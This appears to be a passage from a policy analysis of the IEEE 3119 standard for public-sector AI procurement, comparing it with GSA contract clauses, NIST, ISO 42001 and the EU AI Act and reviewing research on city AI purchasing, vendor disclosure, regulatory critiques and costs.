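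The final clause gives contractors seven days to tell the government about a material change that makes the model more biased, weakens its safeguards or worsens its performance. The government can run its own automated tests and suspend use at any time. Another Wiley Rein alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), adds that contractors have 72 hours to report a material violation and that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service. Federal buyers therefore no longer have to negotiate these points for each language model.

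The clause would help the benefits agency less. It does not apply if the agency's fraud tool is a conventional statistical model. If the vendor adds a chatbot that summarizes claims, the clause would probably cover the chatbot but not the model that flags people. The agency would still have to negotiate notice of changes to that model, even though its errors could harm claimants more than the chatbot's.

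GSA removed most references to the unbiased AI principles from the final text. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity. They must still supply documents related to the principles on request, and the government can test for "unsolicited ideological content". *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomes the cuts and sees them as a sign that the original requirement was unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objects that "ideological content" could mean different things to different people.

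The softer clause did not change M-26-04. An agency that orders a language model through GSA still has to request the four items and include contract requirements on both principles, so it may need to add its own terms to GSA's.

### NIST, ISO and European rules

Compared with guidance outside the federal purchasing rules, IEEE 3119 mainly adds a sequence of steps for the buyer. Like IEEE 3119, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, is voluntary. It organizes risk work under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), which apply to organizations that build or use AI and include risks from outside suppliers. But the framework does not follow a purchase from the first request to the contract. A buyer could use it to decide which harms to measure, and use IEEE 3119 to decide when to measure them and which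 results to write into the contract.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, specifies a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organization uses to control its AI work. An independent auditor can certify that an organization meets the standard. A vendor's certificate is useful evidence in IEEE's vendor evaluation, but it does not replace the separate evaluation of the product.

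The EU AI Act is binding law and places duties on deployers, the organizations that use an AI system in their work. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. Public bodies generally must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The Act originally set most of these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

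The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether people can receive or keep essential benefits. A European agency buying such a system would need logs and clear instructions from the vendor, which are much easier to get before signing the contract. IEEE 3119 can help the agency plan those requests. Under the Act, a legal presumption of compliance comes from following European harmonized standards and covers the requirements for the systems themselves, so an agency does not gain one by following IEEE 3119. IEEE describes its standard as aligned with other frameworks, but this is its own assessment.

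European buyers can take contract wording from the EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement, which a group of public-sector buyers and specialists developed with the European Commission's support. The 2025 edition has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI. Buyers attach the clauses to a larger contract that covers matters such as payment, delivery and liability. Buyers can use the clauses in IEEE's negotiation process, but they still have to fill in details such as the intended use and the required accuracy, based on their earlier work on the problem and the product.

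## Whether buyers can carry it out, and what the evidence shows

Nobody appears to have published a trial of IEEE 3119, and no organization appears to have publicly confirmed adopting it. The standard relies on purchases going through a formal process, vendors answering questions, and staff having the skill and authority to act on the answers. There is better evidence about whether these conditions hold, mostly from US local governments.

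### The search for a trial

Before IEEE published the standard, its authors looked for agencies to try the draft in a regulatory sandbox, a trial on real purchases under relaxed legal constraints. They approached 12 agencies, according to Sumability's summary of an article they wrote. An EU agency and a consortium of UK local governments looked promising, but a sandbox needed lengthy approvals and raised technical and political difficulties. As of December 2026, there seems to be no public account of a trial. Miller and Waters did not mention one when they discussed the standard with NASPO in November 2025.

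Even a successful sandbox trial could not have covered solicitation preparation, which the draft still lacked. Its relaxed rules would also have hidden any conflict with ordinary purchasing law. Such a conflict is a real possibility. Sumability's *New IEEE Standard Aims to Guide Responsible Public Procurement of AI*, a summary of an article by Miller, notes that governments with old regulations and limited capacity could find the standard hard to implement.

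A test under normal rules would be more informative. A state could use the six processes for half of its upcoming AI purchases, chosen at random, and its usual procedure for the rest. A year later, it could compare the two groups' error rates, complaints, delays and abandoned purchases.

### Who uses it

The organization closest to a named adopter is the Queensland Ambulance Service in Australia. Werner van Huffel, who works there, writes in a testimonial that colleagues who took IEEE's course briefed the executive committee and recommended IEEE 3119 as a foundational standard for AI and purchasing. He does not mention whether the committee agreed. The testimonial appears on the IEEE Standards Association's page advertising the course. The page also quotes several people labeled "Early Adopter", but their comments are about the training.

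Waters told NASPO that the "hunger for the guidance" was only beginning. She may be right, but she and Miller help provide training on the standard, so they have a stake in that demand.

### Cheap and free tools bypass the process

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, most of whom worked in IT or innovation departments. They also read purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates. They first posted the study in November 2024, six months before IEEE published its standard. They recruited through personal contacts, which skewed the sample toward large cities, and they did not interview vendors or residents.

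All seven cities used AI from vendors, and five had no capacity to build their own. Much of this AI never went through a solicitation. Employees could buy a tool below a set price with a government purchasing card, sign up for a free service, accept a donation, or join a contract that another government had already negotiated ("piggybacking"). Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches local governments in these ways. The 19 interviews show how governments acquire AI without a solicitation, but they cannot establish what share is acquired this way, because nobody counted purchases.

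A procurement director explained that the dollar limits exist to sort purchases by risk. Price is a poor guide to the risk of an AI tool. One IT director recalled an employee using a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor. The data company Palantir donated its predictive policing software to New Orleans.

These findings most limit the usefulness of the parts of the standard on preparing solicitations and negotiating contracts, because a purchase by card involves neither. IEEE 3119 covers only purchases under a formal contract, so a city could adopt it and still have much of its AI fall outside the standard.

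Problem definition is more workable. Three of the cities had a separate AI review, which can also cover free and cheap tools. A city could use that review to ask whether it needs the tool and which risks it will accept. An analyst in one city was fairly confident of identifying any AI tool, because purchases there went through a single online system. In most of the other cities, IT staff became involved only after a formal solicitation had begun.

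### What vendors will not or cannot disclose

To evaluate vendors, buyers need specific answers from them. Johnson and colleagues heard about some helpful vendors, including one that was open about the limits of its drones, which led a city to avoid using them where they were inaccurate. They heard many more accounts of vendors refusing to share information. Vendors cited intellectual property to avoid answering questions in solicitations. Some would not provide accuracy figures for different demographic groups or say whether they would train models on the city's data.

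The outcome depended on who had the power to stop the purchase. In a city that required an AI review, a director turned down a vendor that called basic performance information "proprietary". In other cities, reviewers lacked that power, and many purchases went ahead anyway.

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied what vendors write in the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions from the GovAI Coalition, a network of US state and local governments. They interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored 39 completed FactSheets on a scale from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3.

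Sixteen of the 39 received the top score for explaining the product's purpose and limits. But 22 received the lowest score on training data, and 21 reported no performance results, including 18 that mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. None of the vendors that reported results had used a publicly available test set, so buyers could not easily compare products.

The interviews help explain why. Some vendors treated the form as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Others feared that competitors would get their methods through public records requests. Vendors that build on another company's model often do not know what data went into it, so a contract clause cannot make them disclose it. A buyer can still put pressure on vendors that have the information but are reluctant to share it.

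The scores are a poor guide to what vendors would disclose in confidence to win a contract, because vendors fill in the FactSheet voluntarily and largely for public view. The two studies are also not fully independent, since they share several authors and Kuehnert and colleagues worked with the coalition's leadership. They cite IEEE 3119 as an example of a reform that relies on structured disclosure, but do not examine how it works.

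Kuehnert and colleagues' findings cast doubt on any vendor evaluation based mainly on self-reports, and the same problem could affect the model cards that federal agencies must request under M-26-04. They recommend using the form to start a conversation and adding audits, pilots or tests, which strengthens the case for IEEE's separate solution evaluation. The findings also suggest that the solicitation should ask for each result with its measure and a description of the test data.

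### Testing and monitoring with the staff available

IEEE 3119 places solution evaluation before contract negotiation, but Johnson and colleagues found that cities had to sign a contract before they could access AI systems behind a vendor's paywall. Cities rarely renegotiated afterward, and several employees regretted the terms once harms appeared. A short trial contract with a right to leave would let a city test a system before committing to it, but the city would have to negotiate the trial contract too.

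Staff also struggled to interpret results. A privacy manager described asking vendors for R-squared, a measure of how well a model's predictions fit the data, without knowing what value would be good enough. She and others wanted clear thresholds, but IEEE 3119 leaves each buyer to set its own risk appetite, so it may not help them.

Once a system was in use, vendors often provided no performance evaluations. One city had to develop its own measures to check whether its gunshot detection system was still effective. A chief information officer welcomed such work as protection against selective reporting, but seven interviewees thought monitoring and audits were the vendor's responsibility. The findings support IEEE's decision to include contract monitoring, but cast doubt on whether cities have the staff for it.

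Vendors also add AI to software that cities already own, so cities get the AI without first defining a problem or evaluating it. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but Zoom was fairly easy to give up. Employees elsewhere could not readily disable new AI features in software they depended on.

Buyers cannot tell from error rates alone whether people can supervise a system properly. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) proposes five kinds of requirement for such supervision, covering explanations, human control, users' skills and workload, record-keeping, and changes in the system's behavior. The paper draws these categories from earlier literature, without a sample of buyers or tenders, and leaves testing to future work.

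Their method turns an ethical principle into a requirement and then into a contract clause. In the earlier illustration, the benefits agency wants people to make the decisions, so it requires that examiners be able to override any flag. The contract then specifies an override function and a log of the flag and the final decision. Before accepting the software, the agency gives examiners realistic cases under normal time pressure and checks whether they reject incorrect flags. Abbasi and colleagues offer useful material for solicitation preparation, solution evaluation, negotiation and monitoring, but no evidence that such clauses improve decisions.

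### The case against regulating AI through purchasing

A more basic objection is that public buyers should not be regulating AI at all. In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, Sanchez-Graells (2023), a legal scholar at the University of Bristol, calls the UK's reliance on them to do so a "regulatory hallucination", a plausible but wrong answer in which policymakers have high confidence. He based his argument on UK policy and EU purchasing law, before IEEE published its standard.

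Sanchez-Graells first argues that to regulate through contracts, a buyer needs to understand both the technology and the purchasing rules. Consulting vendors before the tender may not help much, because they guard their secrets and can steer the buyer toward their own products. He also cites a UK report that found no common industry metrics for evaluating algorithmic systems. The city interviews support his premise. IEEE's scoring rubrics can help a team use the expertise it has, but they cannot make up for the lack of a data analyst.

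His premise about incentives is harder to answer. A purchasing office normally serves the department that wants the product, but to act as a gatekeeper it would have to overrule that department. After the award, the department and the vendor interpret and enforce the contract, and both may prefer to relax a costly requirement, such as giving each claimant a proper explanation. MiDAS shows how this can happen, since Michigan's agency wrote the harmful rules and its vendor coded them. A mixed team like the one Miller recommends makes it easier to raise objections, but someone still needs the power to stop the purchase.

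Sanchez-Graells also considers contract terms a weak tool. A buyer that wants an "explainable" system must decide what kind of explanation would count, and experts disagree about the methods. Under EU case law, buyers do not assess compliance with performance conditions when they award a contract, so they risk choosing "the best liar". If the vendor later breaks its promise, the buyer may receive only financial compensation, and vendor lock-in may prevent it from leaving quickly. These problems are serious for promises about future audits or updates, but less so for error rates that a buyer can measure before the award.

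Buyers who cannot define their own requirements tend to rely on industry standards. Orla Lynskey, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, explains that the vendor then translates public principles into technical measures, using industry standards or its own preferences. AI is also hard to standardize because its risks depend on the use, according to an article from the Open Contracting Partnership. A laboratory can show that a paint is safe for toys without knowing which toys, but it cannot show that a complex AI system is safe without knowing how it will be used. IEEE 3119 avoids part of this difficulty because it is a process standard, but the difficulty returns if the buyer copies a vendor's performance measures into the contract.

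Sanchez-Graells proposes an independent authority to approve standards and license the use of AI across the public sector. He has also praised a Washington State bill that would have the state's chief information officer approve AI purchases after inviting public comment. The bill would move the decision outside the purchasing team without requiring a new regulator.

Miller and Waters are more hopeful about purchasing. Miller told NASPO that it is "the absolute place where your governance strategy is operationalized". A commitment to fairness, for example, has little effect until someone rejects an unfair product or writes a limit into a contract. They also expect buyers to change what vendors offer. According to Sumability's summary of Miller's article, one of the standard's aims is to provoke vendors to be more open about risks.

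The FactSheets provide some discouraging evidence on this second claim. The GovAI Coalition has grown to over 600 public organizations, and vendors generally have to submit a FactSheet to join, yet many leave out performance results. However, the coalition mainly checks that the forms are complete, so vendors face little consequence for vague answers. They might disclose more if vague answers lost them sales.

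Without an authority like the one Sanchez-Graells proposes, an agency has to rely on its contract and any general law that applies. His argument is a strong reason not to treat IEEE 3119 as a substitute for regulation, but it gives agencies much less reason to buy AI without using the standard.

### Cost and the free alternatives

One reseller charges $179 for a PDF of the standard and $224 for a printed copy. IEEE (2023) announced a program that gives away selected standards on AI ethics, but it sells this one. Residents and losing bidders who want to check whether an agency followed the standard have to buy it too. IEEE offers volume discounts to governments. The course takes four to five hours and includes a PDF of the standard.

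For most agencies, staff time will cost more than the document. Five people reading 177 pages each at two minutes a page would spend about 30 hours in total before starting the purchase. That is reasonable for software that screens benefit claims, but excessive for a $20 subscription that helps one employee edit letters. Johnson and colleagues found that employees in smaller cities were less likely to know about existing resources and felt overwhelmed by the hype around new AI tools.

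Free tools are shorter, and buyers can more easily use only the parts they need. The GovAI Coalition offers a contract addendum as well as the FactSheet. The addendum requires vendors to plan for incidents, fix them, and give the government a way to monitor and audit performance. Most of the interviewed cities planned to pick out the items they considered most important. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* organizes its advice by type of purchase and explains why accuracy alone can mislead.

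| | IEEE 3119 | GovAI Coalition | Open Contracting Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $179 as a PDF | Free | Free |
| Format | 177 pages with six processes and over 26 tools | 23-question form, contract addendum, registry of completed forms | Online tips and sample contract clauses |
| Best suited to | High-risk purchases with a formal contract | Opening talks with vendors and drafting terms | Quick guidance for different types of purchase |
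| Main weakness | Demands considerable staff time | Vendors' answers often lack test results | Little help with a full risk assessment |

The Open Contracting Partnership's guide is the only one of the three with a separate checklist for purchases below the dollar limit, covering security and compliance documents, service guarantees, and costs. These checks would suit the letter-editing subscription, but they do not include error rates or bias, so a cheap tool that ranks job applicants could pass them. A small government would do better to choose its procedure by how much the tool could harm people, and to save the full IEEE process for the few purchases where that harm could be serious.

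Small governments could also share the work. A state or large city could carry out the six processes and let towns join the resulting contract. Governments that join a contract often accept its existing terms, so the lead buyer would need to include strong terms from the start. Each town would still have to test the system on its own cases.
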